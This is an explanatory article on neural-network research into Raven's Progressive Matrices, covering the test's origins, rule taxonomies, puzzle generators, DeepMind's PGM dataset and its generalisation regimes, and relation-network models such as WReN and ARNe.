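# Deep learning on Raven's Progressive Matrices: datasets, relation networks and the state of abstract visual reasoning

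## The matrix test and the first neural attempts, to 2017

Raven's Progressive Matrices are picture puzzles that psychologists have used since the 1930s to measure reasoning ability without relying on language. A typical item, or matrix problem, shows a 3×3 grid of simple drawings with the bottom-right one missing. The test-taker works out how the drawings change across the grid and picks the missing one from usually eight candidates. The eight drawings in the grid are called the context panels, and the candidates are called the answer panels. Random guessing among eight answers is right 12.5% of the time, and researchers compare most results in the field with this chance level.

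Since 2017, AI researchers have trained neural networks on puzzles of this kind. They want to know whether a network can find an abstract rule in a set of pictures and apply it to new ones, or only learns surface regularities in its training data. Much of the argument depends on how closely the network's task resembles the one people face.

### The human test

John Raven, a psychologist who had studied with Charles Spearman, devised the test while working with the geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose, and the two published a first account of it in 1936. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, attribute the test's unusual form to Raven's research on the genetic and environmental causes of intellectual disability, which meant testing parents and children of all ages in homes, schools and workplaces. Existing intelligence tests took hours,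 some participants could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions, so Raven needed short, self-explanatory items.

The Standard Progressive Matrices followed in 1938, with 60 items in five sets of rising difficulty. In 1947 Raven added a coloured version for young children and the Advanced Progressive Matrices for people who find the standard test too easy. The opening items of the standard test are single patterns with a piece cut out, or 2×2 grids, each with six possible answers. AI researchers have mostly worked with the 3×3 grids that come later. Psychologists still use the test. A 2026 brain study, *The latent organization of white matter microstructure*, used scores on a revised edition to measure fluid intelligence.

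Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain this. He distinguished two components of *g*: eductive ability (making sense of a confusing situation) and reproductive ability (recalling what one has learned). Raven designed his matrices to test eductive ability and wrote a vocabulary test for reproductive ability. Many authors now use Raymond Cattell's term "fluid intelligence" instead, meaning the ability to see complex relationships when one can't simply recall the answer. Yang and Kunda warn that the terms are not quite interchangeable, because Spearman's components only work together, whereas Cattell treated fluid intelligence as a factor that influences performance separately.

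The evidence that the test measures this ability comes from correlations between test scores. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) cites other psychologists' maps of the correlations between many ability tests, including a map based on 241 high-school students. Raven's test lies at the centre of these maps, close to other complex reasoning tests, while simpler tests cluster into verbal, numerical and spatial groups towards the edge. A person's Raven score therefore helps predict how they will do even on tests that contain no pictures. But these correlations were found in people, and a machine that solves matrices may not do well on the neighbouring tests.

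On the test's first item, the examiner shows which answer is correct but never explains why, because the test measures the ability to work out what sort of pattern counts. Easy items then prepare test-takers for harder ones. A network that has trained on many thousands of solved puzzles takes the test under very different conditions. Yang and Kunda call it "a big misuse of these tests" to treat the matrices as plain problem-solving exercises and then make large claims about the abilities of AI systems.

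### Five kinds of rule

Generating new puzzles requires knowing what the existing ones contain. Carpenter and colleagues went through each problem in the Advanced Progressive Matrices and found that five types of rule cover almost all of them. A rule is a relation that an attribute obeys along a row or column, and an attribute is a property of the drawings that can vary, such as shape, size, colour, number or position.

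| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | The value stays the same, but may differ in the next row | 2, 2, 2 |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | The value rises or falls from each panel to the next | 1, 2, 3 |
| Figure addition or subtraction | Adding or removing figures turns the first two panels into the third | vertical line, horizontal line, cross |
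| Distribution of three values | Three values appear once each, in any order | diamond, triangle, square |
| Distribution of two values | A figure appears in two panels and is absent from the third | line, line, nothing |

The categories overlap. An arrow that points to twelve, four and eight o'clock fits both a distribution of three values and a progression in which the arrow turns 120 degrees at each step. A distribution of two values is equivalent to the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"), under which the third panel contains a figure exactly when only one of the first two does. Later datasets use the XOR description.

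Most problems combine several rules, and people start to make mistakes on these. Carpenter and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 students on 34 problems and found that the number of rules in a problem, not counting constant ones, accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between problems. In a separate experiment with 45 students, errors on Raven's test correlated at 0.77 with errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle. The experimenters had taught everyone the puzzle's strategy beforehand, so the remaining difficulty was keeping track of nested goals. Much of the difficulty people have with Raven's test therefore seems to come from limits on working memory, and there is no strong reason to expect a computer to find the same problems hard.

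The same authors describe another difficulty, which they call correspondence finding. Before testing a rule, a solver must decide which figures in neighbouring panels belong together. If one panel contains a shaded square and the next contains a shaded triangle and a plain square, the shaded square could correspond to either figure.

Carpenter and colleagues also wrote two programs that solve the problems. FAIRAVEN performed like the median student in their sample and BETTERAVEN like one of the best. The researchers typed in a symbolic description of each panel, such as "diamond" or "vertical line", instead of giving the programs images. They based these descriptions on how a separate group of people had described the panels. Neural networks start from pixels, so they also have to extract the features that these programs were given.

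### A small problem worked through

Suppose every panel contains copies of a single shape. The number of shapes and the number of sides on each then describe the panel completely. The pair (2, 3) stands for two triangles.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (1, 4) | (2, 3) | (3, 5) |
| Row 2 | (2, 5) | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Row 3 | (3, 3) | (4, 5) | ? |

The first attribute to check is the number of shapes. Row 1 has 1, 2 and 3 shapes, which fits both a progression with a step of one and addition, because 1 + 2 = 3. Row 2 has 2, 3 and 4, which rules out addition, because 2 + 3 = 5. The rule is therefore the progression, so row 3, which starts with 3 and 4, continues with 5.

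The number of sides is 4, 3, 5 in row 1 and 5, 4, 3 in row 2. The rows have no common step, but each contains the values 3, 4 and 5 exactly once, which is a distribution of three values. Row 3 already has 3 and 5, so the missing value is 4. The answer is (5, 4), or five squares.

Let the eight answer panels be (5, 4), (5, 3), (5, 5), (5, 6), (3, 4), (4, 4), (6, 4) and (7, 4). Five triangles, pentagons or hexagons break the rule on shape, and three, four, six or seven squares break the progression in number. Someone who inferred addition from the first row would compute 3 + 4 and choose the seven squares.

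An ingenious person could invent a rule to justify any of the eight answer choices, because the test includes no definition of a correct answer. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) observe in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* that, in practice, the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification.

### Why networks needed generated puzzles

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds it examples with known answers and gradually changes the weights to reduce the errors. With few examples, the weights can end up encoding the individual answers. The original tests contain about 100 items by Yang and Kunda's count, but learning systems need millions. In *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) doubt that the standard set would be enough even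 for simple statistical models.

Psychologists had wanted more puzzles for their own reasons, such as testing the same people repeatedly. *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (Yang, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) reports that as early as 1986, Hornke and Habon wrote a step-by-step procedure and hired university students to carry it out by hand, which produced 648 puzzles.

The first widely known software for generating matrix puzzles came from Laura Matzen and colleagues in 2010, and its puzzles are called Sandia matrices. They modelled the program on the 3×3 items of the standard test, among which they identified two basic types. In a transformation problem, an attribute such as shading, orientation or size changes step by step in some direction. In a logic problem, the program combines overlaid figures using operations such as AND, OR and XOR. To create wrong answers, it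 copies a panel from the grid, alters the correct answer at random or mixes features from several panels, much as Raven had done. Yang and colleagues report that people found a bank of 840 generated items about as hard as the originals overall. The match holds best for problems with one or two rules. Małkiński and Mańdziuk note that generated items with more rules were generally harder, and the standard test has no three-rule items for comparison.

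*Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Wang and Su, 2015) replaced the list of observed patterns with a formal definition. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the values of one attribute across a row. In a unary relation, each value determines the next, so that *y* = *f*(*x*) and *z* = *g*(*y*). The program uses the same step twice, which gives a progression. In a binary relation, two values determine the third, *z* = *f*(*x*, *y*), where *f* is AND, OR or XOR. In a ternary relation, the three values form the same set in every row. The worked problem above has a unary relation on number and a ternary relation on shape.

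Wang and Su also defined a valid puzzle as one with at least one rule and exactly one answer panel that satisfies all its rules. No rule may be superfluous, so overlooking any rule must leave at least two possible answers. The worked problem meets this last condition, since the number rule alone leaves four candidates and the shape rule alone leaves five.

The program considers only the cases in which a solver overlooks one rule, because checking every combination of overlooked rules would be slow. These cases are enough, since an answer that satisfies a larger set of rules also satisfies every smaller set inside it. The program takes the correct answer, changes the attribute that one rule controls and repeats this for each rule until it has seven wrong answers. It took less than four milliseconds per puzzle on average on a desktop computer.

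To test whether their generated puzzles resembled real ones, Wang and Su gave 24 volunteers 30 items from the Advanced Progressive Matrices and 30 generated items. Error rates were statistically equivalent, but the evidence is weaker for three-rule problems. Wang and Su tolerated a difference in error rate of about 9 percentage points for one-rule problems and about 24 points for three-rule problems, and the latter is large enough to hide a real difference. In a follow-up with the same volunteers, one-rule and two-rule problems were clearly harder when attributes that no rule controlled varied randomly. The program could not reproduce a few of the original items because Wang and Su had not implemented the transformations those items used.

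### Hoshen and Werman's network

The first attempt to test a deep network on this sort of problem used simpler puzzles. In *The IQ of Neural Networks*, Hoshen and Werman (2017) built a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier that slides small grids of weights across an image so that it can detect the same edge or corner anywhere in it. Several convolutional layers in a row turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. Most later models compute an embedding for each panel before they compare panels.

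A network of this kind gives each candidate answer a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, where the probability of answer *j* is exp(*s*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all the candidates. If all eight scores are equal, each answer has a probability of 12.5%. If one answer scores 3 and the other seven score 0, the first has a probability of about 74%. The network chooses the answer with the highest probability, and training raises the probability of the correct one.

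Researchers normally divide their puzzles into three sets. They adjust the network's weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and measure final accuracy on a test set used for neither. Hoshen and Werman report using 100,000 generated images for training and 1,000 for testing.

To make a question, their program drew a shape, applied a transformation such as a rotation or an enlargement to get a second image, and applied it again to get the correct answer. Other questions involved reflection, number, colour or the addition of a shape. The network received the first two images and four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. It had four convolutional layers and a final softmax layer, and chose correctly in 92.8% of cases. Networks trained on a single type of question reached 100% on size, reflection and addition, and 91.4% on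 number, the weakest type. A second network, given no options, compressed the first two images into 32 numbers and drew the next image from them, correctly in outline but with some blur.

Hoshen and Werman then tried the multiple-choice network on 40 questions from tests that Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation uses, and it answered 38 correctly. They placed this within the top 5% of people aged 20 to 70, equivalent to an IQ above 127. The IQ figure is hard to defend, because the sample was small and most of the questions involved reflection or addition, which the specialised networks had solved without error. Hoshen and Werman had also studied real IQ tests to make their training data realistic. Barrett and colleagues point out that people can invalidate such a test by preparing too much for it, and they consider the danger greater for neural networks because of their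 capacity to memorise.

The experiment also left out complete matrices. With only two images in sequence, a solver has no second row to check a guess against, and so cannot resolve the ambiguity between progression and addition in the worked problem. Two images also cannot express a distribution of three values, which becomes visible only when the same three values return in another row. A full matrix problem has sixteen panels, but this network accepted six images, and Hoshen and Werman acknowledged that the Advanced Progressive Matrices did not fit its architecture.

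## The PGM dataset and its eight generalisation tests, 2018

In 2018 Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind released Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), the first large dataset of complete matrix problems for neural networks. It comes in eight versions, seven of which test whether a network can solve problems that differ from its training examples in some defined way.

Barrett and colleagues explain in a blog post that a person taking a reasoning test may already know about progressions from watching plants grow or a bank balance gather interest, and can apply that knowledge to the puzzles. They could not give a network comparable experience, so they designed PGM to measure how well it transfers what it learns from one controlled set of puzzles to another. If a network trained only on increases in the number or size of shapes then solves puzzles in which the colour intensity increases, it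 has probably learned a notion of increase that does not depend on the attribute.

### How the generator builds a problem

The generator draws on Carpenter and colleagues' list of rules and on Wang and Su's formal method. It represents each rule as a triple [relation, object, attribute], where the object is either "shape" or "line". Shapes are closed figures in fixed places on a small 3×3 grid inside the panel. Lines form a background drawing that spans the whole panel, and the two layers vary independently.

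PGM uses five relations. Progression works as in the worked problem above, and "consistent union" is another name for a distribution of three values. The other three are logical operations on the contents of the first two panels. XOR is described above, OR keeps everything that appears in either panel, and AND keeps only what they share. Yang and Kunda find that this set nearly matches the 1990 set. AND is the only new relation, since OR and XOR cover figure addition and subtraction and the distribution of two values, and an attribute that stays constant needs no triple.

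Not every relation makes sense for every attribute. A progression needs an order, for example, and the types of line have none. Barrett and colleagues allow these combinations:

| Object and attribute | Possible values | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Shape size | 10 sizes | All five |
| Shape colour | 10 shades of grey | All five |
| Shape type | Circle, triangle, square, pentagon, hexagon, octagon, star | All five |
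| Shape number | 0 to 9 | Progression, consistent union |
| Shape position | 9 places on the small grid | XOR, OR, AND |
| Line colour | 10 shades of grey | All five |
| Line type | Two diagonals, vertical, horizontal, diamond, circle | XOR, OR, AND, consistent union |

That makes 29 triples. To build a problem, the program first picks one to four of them at random. It never combines a rule on number with a rule on position, because filling or emptying places on the grid also changes the count. After inspecting the data themselves, Yang and colleagues add that the program also decides whether each rule runs along the rows or down the columns.

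The program then chooses values that obey the rules. The remaining attributes either keep one value across the grid or vary at random as distractors, as long as they do not create an accidental rule. Raven's harder items also contain such distractors. The program then draws the panels as 160×160-pixel images. Barrett and colleagues trained their networks on 80×80 versions. Jahrens and Martinetz (2020) report in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* that the smaller size reduces computation without harming accuracy.

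Take the triple [AND, shape, position]. The table below gives one possible realisation, listing the places in each panel that contain a shape.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | top left, centre | centre, bottom right | centre |
| Row 2 | top left, top right, bottom left | top right, bottom left | top right, bottom left |
| Row 3 | centre, top right, bottom right | top left, top right, bottom right | ? |

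The first two panels of row 3 share the top-right and bottom-right places, so the missing panel has shapes only there. In a version with distractors, the shapes might also differ in type and colour, with various lines behind them, without affecting the answer. Changing the positions would give a new problem with the same structure. Most PGM problems have as few rules as this one, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk put the average at 1.37.

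### The eight regimes

Each version of the dataset, called a generalisation regime, contains 1.2 million training problems, 20,000 validation problems and 200,000 test problems. In the neutral regime, all three sets come from the same distribution. In the other seven, only the training and validation sets do.

| Regime | How the test problems differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | New drawings, but the same possible triples and values | [progression, shape, size] occurs in both sets, in different pictures |
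| Interpolation | Sizes and colours lie between the training values | Sizes 2, 4 and 6 in training; 3, 5 and 7 in the test |
| Extrapolation | Sizes and colours come from the upper half of the range, training values from the lower half | Sizes 1, 2 and 4 in training; 6, 8 and 9 in the test |
| Held-out shape-colour | Every problem has a rule on the colour of shapes, which no training problem has | A progression in line colour in training; one in shape colour in the test |
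| Held-out line-type | Every problem has a rule on the type of line, which no training problem has | OR on shape type in training; OR on line type in the test |
| Held-out triples | Every problem contains one of seven triples absent from training | XOR on shape colour and progressions in shape size in training; XOR on shape size in the test |
| Held-out pairs of triples | Every problem combines two triples that occur only separately in training | A progression in shape size together with OR on line type |
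| Held-out attribute pairs | Every problem has rules on two attributes that never have rules together in training | Any rule on shape size together with any rule on line colour |

The numbers in the last three regimes follow from the list of triples. Barrett and colleagues held out seven triples at random, one for each row of the attribute table. Since shape number has only two relations, this leaves just one of them for training. The 29 triples form 406 pairs, or 400 without the six that join number with position. The researchers used 360 of these for training and 40 for testing. The seven attributes form 21 pairs, or 20 without number and position, of which they used 16 for training and four for testing.

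Their paper describes the training set for held-out attribute pairs as containing triples with the first attribute "and" the second, which could suggest that the two occur together. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has "or" instead, which fits the purpose of the regime because both attributes should be familiar and only their combination new. Holding out attribute pairs is stricter than holding out pairs of triples, where the same two attributes can still appear together in training under other relations.

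Accuracies in different regimes are hard to compare directly. Barrett and colleagues caution that the test sets may differ in complexity, and the interpolation and extrapolation training sets are easier than the neutral one because size and colour have half as many values. The drop from validation to test accuracy within a regime is more informative.

A network that fails a regime does not necessarily lack the abstract concept. In the shape-colour regime, the colours of shapes can vary in training as distractors but never determine the answer. Training therefore rewards a network for discarding information that the test requires. A low score could come from either discarding that information or being unable to transfer a rule. Barrett and colleagues expect that a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines would have almost no trouble applying it to the colour of shapes, but might be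 unsure what XOR means for sizes.

In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) raise the concern that test problems for the held-out triples can mix familiar and unfamiliar rules, so a network may get some of them right using the familiar rules alone. The concern applies only to problems with more than one rule, because a single-rule test problem must use a held-out triple.

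Later results suggest that the regimes differ greatly in difficulty. In *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Małkiński and Mańdziuk list the scores of seven networks. The best scores were 99.1% in the neutral regime, 97.7% on held-out pairs of triples and 93.7% on held-out attribute pairs, but no network exceeded 16.9% on held-out shape-colour. Extra training on labels that name the rules did not close this gap for the network in *Johnny* (2025), which reached 98.0% in both of the pair regimes but 14.0% on shape-colour and 13.0% on extrapolation.

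Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, still count this gap among the field's central problems and say that models fall to near chance on extrapolation and held-out attributes. This slightly overstates the failure on extrapolation, where one of the seven networks reached 39.3%.

Testing a model on all eight regimes takes a lot of computation. Together they hold more than 11 million problems, and TensorFlow's catalogue lists each regime at 36 to 42 gibibytes. Małkiński and Mańdziuk wrote in their survey that this often limits how many models researchers can evaluate.

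### Ordinary networks on the neutral regime

Barrett and colleagues first tried standard architectures on the neutral regime, where the test problems are as similar to the training problems as they can be without repeating them. The simplest was a four-layer convolutional network followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers. It received all sixteen panels at once and chose the correct answer 33.0% of the time. Hoshen and Werman's network, which had done well on simpler questions, was of the same type.

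An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence in order and keeps a memory of earlier steps, reached 35.8%. A small convolutional network first turned each panel into an embedding with a label for its position, and the LSTM then processed the panels one at a time. ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, reached 42.0%, and versions with 101 and 152 layers did no better.

Changing how the network received the candidates helped more than adding depth. The researchers built a variant called Wild-ResNet, which scores each candidate separately, taking the eight context panels and that one answer panel as input. Because the same weights score all eight candidates, the network does not have to learn separately what a correct answer looks like in each position on the list. Wild-ResNet reached 48.0%. The Wild Relation Network, which they designed for these puzzles, also compares panels in pairs and reached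 62.6%.

In *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation from cognitive psychology for why good image classifiers did so badly on PGM, even with 1.2 million examples to learn from. Convolutional networks suit perceptual concepts, such as "cup", which group things by how they look. A relational concept, such as "same size", applies only to two or more things together, and those things can look like anything. In PGM, a panel with three grey squares may be right in one problem and wrong in the next, so its appearance is of little use without the rest of the grid.

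### The context-blind control

Its appearance may still help. To find out how much, Barrett and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on the eight answer panels without the grid. This context-blind model scored 22.4%, above the 12.5% expected by chance if the panels contained no clue to the correct one.

Random guessing on 200,000 test problems would score within about 0.15 percentage points of 12.5% in 19 out of 20 attempts, so luck can't explain the difference. The answer panels must therefore contain statistical regularities that distinguish the correct one. In the previous section's worked problem, for example, five is the most common number of shapes among the eight answers and four is the most common number of sides, so a solver could pick the five squares without looking at the grid. It is unclear which regularities the network used in PGM, because Barrett and colleagues did not release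 the generator or explain in their paper how it makes the wrong answers.

The clues are stronger for some rules than for others. Among problems with a single rule, the blind network scored 30.1% on OR and 28.0% on consistent union, but only 15.7% on progressions. OR combines the contents of two panels in the third, so the correct answer may tend to contain more than the other choices. Scores varied little with the number of rules, staying between 21.2% and 23.6%.

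The convolutional network's 33.0% is well above chance but only about 11 points above the blind ResNet's 22.4%. For a rough estimate, suppose that a network really solves a share *p* of the problems and does as well as the blind ResNet on the rest. Its accuracy is then *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.224. On this assumption, the convolutional network solves about 14% of the problems, ResNet-50 about 25% and Wild-ResNet about 33%. The real shares could be higher, because a network that receives the grid may not pick up the same clues as the blind ResNet.

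Regularities in the answers mostly stop helping when the test set differs from the training set. The blind network scored 18.4% on interpolation and between 11.6% and 15.0% in the other six regimes. A high score on held-out pairs of triples, for example, is therefore difficult to explain by these regularities.

A dataset's answer panels can contain clues even when a blind network scores low. When Barrett and colleagues also trained the blind network to name the rules of each problem, its accuracy in the neutral regime fell to 13.5%. The answer panels had not changed, so the clues were still there and this network had failed to use them. The blind score is therefore a minimum for how much the answers reveal, since a different network might find more.

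A score above chance does not always call for a new dataset. Yang and colleagues point out that wrong answers have to resemble the correct one, or a solver could dismiss them at a glance. This resemblance can itself give a slight clue to the answer, so they would accept a blind score slightly above the 12.5% expected by chance and leave the limit to the researcher's judgement. Blind models scored above 70% on RAVEN, a dataset from 2019, which is far above any limit this reasoning would allow.

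### Why there is no human baseline

Barrett and colleagues did not publish a human score for PGM. They thought a comparison would be misleading, because people normally take such tests without the training the networks had.

Barrett and colleagues printed 18 sample questions to show readers how difficult the problems are. Eleven have one rule, six have two and one has three, which is close to the mix in the dataset. The samples are visually easier, however, because they use only four clearly distinct sizes and shades instead of ten. In informal trials, people with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers "would often fail to answer all the questions". That could mean that newcomers got almost everything wrong, or that they left some questions unanswered. Yang and colleagues take it the first way and conclude that PGM problems separate people too sharply to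 be a useful measure of human ability. Barrett and colleagues do not say how many people took part or how long they had, so the trials are weak evidence on either reading, but they do suggest that practice matters a great deal for people too.

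## Relation networks, from panel pairs to several layers, 2017 to 2021

The Wild Relation Network (WReN) performed best of the networks that Barrett and colleagues first tried on PGM. It is built around a relation network, a module that Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* to answer questions about pictures. Over the next few years, other researchers changed the module's input, how it compares panels and how it learns. Accuracy in PGM's neutral regime rose from 62.6% to 98.0%, but none of these networks reached 20% in the extrapolation regime.

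### The relation network

A relation network takes a set of objects, each in the form of a list of numbers, and computes

RN(*O*) = *f*( Σ *g*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ) )

The functions *f* and *g* are both small MLPs. For each pair of objects, *g* produces a list of numbers that describes the relation between them. The module adds these lists entry by entry over all pairs, and *f* computes the answer from the total. Training adjusts both functions using only the right answers, so *g* has to learn which relations matter.

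Suppose the task is to decide whether a picture contains two shapes of the same size. If *g* gives 1 for two different shapes of equal size and 0 for every other pair, the total over all pairs is zero exactly when all the sizes differ. Then *f* only has to check whether the total is above zero. In practice *g* produces hundreds of numbers instead of one, so it can represent many relations at once.

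Using the same *g* for every pair reduces what the network has to learn, since an MLP that received all *n* objects together would have to learn the same comparison separately for each of the *n*² pairs. The network sums the outputs of *g*, so the order of the objects does not affect the result.

Santoro and colleagues tested the module on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-drawn spheres, cubes and cylinders, without marking the objects in the pictures. A convolutional network divided each picture into a grid of cells, and the relation network treated every cell as an object. The relation network answered 95.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the best earlier network trained on the same pictures and questions, and 92.6% for people.

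A simpler dataset of coloured squares and circles showed more directly what the module adds. A convolutional network with a relation network on top scored above 94% both on questions about a single shape and on questions that compare shapes. Replacing the relation network with an MLP left the model as accurate on single shapes, but it reached only 63% on comparisons.

### How WReN scores an answer

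Barrett and colleagues named their network after Mary Wild, who helped her husband John Raven develop the matrices. Each object in the network is a whole panel, represented by the same kind of position-labelled embedding that the LSTM received. The labels are necessary because the sum would otherwise discard the panels' order.

To score a candidate, WReN takes its embedding and the eight context embeddings and forms all 9 × 9 = 81 ordered pairs, including each panel paired with itself. It applies *g* to each pair, adds up the resulting lists of 512 numbers and uses *f* to turn the total into a single score. It scores all eight candidates with the same weights and passes the scores to a softmax.

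Of the 81 pairs, 64 contain only context panels and contribute the same amount for every candidate, so the differences between the scores must come from the 17 pairs that include the candidate. The 64 context pairs still matter because they contain the information about which rules the candidate has to fit.

### Rules that join three panels

Most rules in a matrix problem connect the three panels of a row or column, but *g* receives only two panels at a time. This limitation is more serious for some rules than for others. Comparing neighbouring panels is enough for a progression, because PGM only requires the values to rise along the row or column.

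The logical rules are less obvious. Take one place in the panels of a row, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if the first, second or third panel has a shape there and 0 if it does not. Under AND, *c* must be 1 exactly when *a* and *b* are both 1. A sum over pairs can check this with the expression

*ab* − 2*ac* − 2*bc* + 3*c*

No term contains all three values. The expression is 0 for the four rows that obey AND, and at least 1 for the four that break it. For example, it is 1 when the first two panels have a shape and the third does not. Swapping the roles of 0 and 1 gives a similar test for OR.

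No such test exists for XOR. The rows that obey it are 000, 011, 101 and 110, and the rows that break it are 001, 010, 100 and 111. For any two panels, the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 each occur once among the correct rows and once among the incorrect ones. Any sum of pair terms therefore has the same total over both groups, so it can't be zero for every correct row and positive for every incorrect one. That leaves *f* to tell the two groups apart. It could, for instance, use the number of panels with a shape, which is 0 or 2 in a correct row and 1 or 3 in an incorrect one. But it would have to do so for every place and every row at once, from a single list that mixes all 81 pairs.

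WReN's results only partly fit this analysis. On problems with a single rule, its accuracy was lowest on XOR, at 53.2%, and highest on OR and AND, at 64.7% and 63.2%. But its accuracy on progressions was second lowest, at 55.4%, even though comparing pairs is enough to check them.

WReN's accuracy depended much more on the attribute than on the relation. It solved 80.1% of the problems about the number of shapes and 77.3% of those about position, but only 58.9% of those about colour and 26.4% of those about size. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it struggled to tell similar sizes apart. Accuracy also rose from 62.6% to 78.3% on a version of the dataset without distractors. Much of the difficulty may therefore have been in extracting the right features from the panels, before comparing them.

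### WReN in the eight regimes

Barrett and colleagues trained WReN separately in each regime, first on the answers alone and then with auxiliary training, in which the network also learns to identify the rules of each problem. The labels are twelve yes-or-no values, one for each of the two objects, five attributes and five relations. A problem with the triples [progression, shape, number] and [OR, line, type] has positive labels for shape, line, number, type, progression and OR, but the labels do not show which relation belongs to which attribute. Auxiliary training minimises the error on the answer plus ten times the error on the labels. At test time, the network receives only the panels.

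| Regime | Validation, answers only | Test, answers only | Validation, with rule labels | Test, with rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0% | 62.6% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Interpolation | 79.0% | 64.4% | 92.3% | 67.4% |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 63.9% | 41.9% | 74.5% | 56.3% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% | 73.4% | 51.7% |
| Held-out triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 80.0% | 20.1% |
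| Extrapolation | 69.3% | 17.2% | 93.6% | 15.5% |
| Held-out line-type | 59.5% | 14.4% | 78.1% | 16.4% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 59.1% | 12.5% | 85.2% | 13.0% |

Without labels, WReN transferred best to sizes and colours between those it had trained on (interpolation), and next best to new combinations of familiar triples. It failed completely on attributes that had never carried a rule in training, scoring 14.4% on line type and 12.5% on shape colour, the same as the context-blind ResNet. The largest drop from validation to test was on extrapolation. Extrapolation problems have the same abstract structure as interpolation problems, so Barrett and colleagues suspect that the network failed to process sizes and shades outside its training range.

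Rule labels raised validation accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in every regime. They also raised test accuracy by 14 to 25 points in the neutral regime and in the two regimes that recombine familiar parts. In the other regimes, test accuracy gained at most 3 points. The contrast was clearest in the extrapolation regime, where validation accuracy rose from 69.3% to 93.6% while test accuracy fell from 17.2% to 15.5%.

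The labels also allow a comparison between the network's answers and the rules it predicts. In the neutral regime, WReN chose the correct panel 87.4% of the time when it predicted the rules correctly and 34.8% of the time when it did not. Together with the overall score of 76.9%, these figures imply that it predicted the rules correctly in about 80% of the problems. Predicting the relation correctly mattered most. Accuracy was 86.8% when WReN did so and 32.1% when it did not, compared with 79.5% and 49.0% for the attribute.

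The network may work out the rule first and then apply it, but the same figures would result if some problems were harder than others, for example because the sizes in them are difficult to tell apart. Such problems would lead to errors in both the answer and the labels.

### Changing the embeddings

Steenbrugge, Leroux and colleagues (2018) suspected that WReN's embeddings were at fault. In *Improving Generalization for Abstract Reasoning Tasks Using Disentangled Feature Representations*, they trained a second network to redraw panels from the embeddings. The redrawn panels lacked the properties that the rules refer to. They took this as a sign that the convolutional network had learned specific visual features of the training examples instead.

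Their own version, VAE-WReN, learns its embeddings separately with a variational autoencoder, which needs no answers or rule labels. An encoder compresses each panel into 64 numbers, and a decoder redraws the panel from them. A penalty encourages each number to represent one property, such as the shape in a particular place. Researchers call this a disentangled representation. A strong penalty makes small details disappear from the redrawn panels, so Steenbrugge and colleagues started with a weak one and gradually increased it. They then trained the rest of WReN on top of the finished encoder and finally fine-tuned the whole model.

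VAE-WReN scored 64.2% in the neutral regime, 1.6 points more than WReN. It also outscored WReN on held-out pairs of triples (43.6%, 1.7 points more), held-out attribute pairs (36.8%, 9.6 points more) and held-out triples (24.6%, 5.6 points more).

The largest of these gains, on held-out attribute pairs, is weak evidence of better generalisation, because validation accuracy also rose, from 46.7% to 70.1%, and the gap between validation and test grew. WReN's original training in this regime had probably gone badly. The result on held-out triples is better evidence, because VAE-WReN scored lower than WReN on the validation set but higher on the test set.

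Van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, tested WReN with several kinds of input on simpler puzzles of their own. Embeddings from a separately trained encoder worked better than those WReN learned from scratch. The researchers did not find this surprising, because the encoder had learned from additional images. When they gave WReN the true properties of each panel instead of an image, it did well after a few training steps. This again suggests that extracting the properties was a large part of the difficulty.

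Hahne, Lüddecke and colleagues (2019) introduced the Attention Relation Network (ARNe) in *Attention on Abstract Visual Reasoning*. It uses six Transformer layers to let the panels' embeddings influence one another before the final comparison. Each layer computes how relevant the other panels are to each panel, then updates that panel's embedding with a mixture of theirs, weighted by relevance. The embedding of the third panel in a row can then contain information about the first two. ARNe applies *g* to the updated embeddings one by one instead of in pairs.

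With rule labels, ARNe reached 88.2% in the neutral regime. The published figure for WReN with labels is 76.9%, but Hahne and colleagues got 79.0% with their own implementation, so the fairer estimate of the improvement is about 9 points. When they replaced ARNe's attention step with ordinary layers, its accuracy fell to 44.6%.

ARNe stayed at chance level without the labels, even on its training problems. On extrapolation, ARNe with labels scored 98.9% on the validation set and 17.8% on the test set.

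Hahne and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by about 15 points with 80×80-pixel images, the size that Jahrens and Martinetz considered harmless. Since most groups used the smaller images, image size could explain part of the difference between published scores.

### Triples and graphs

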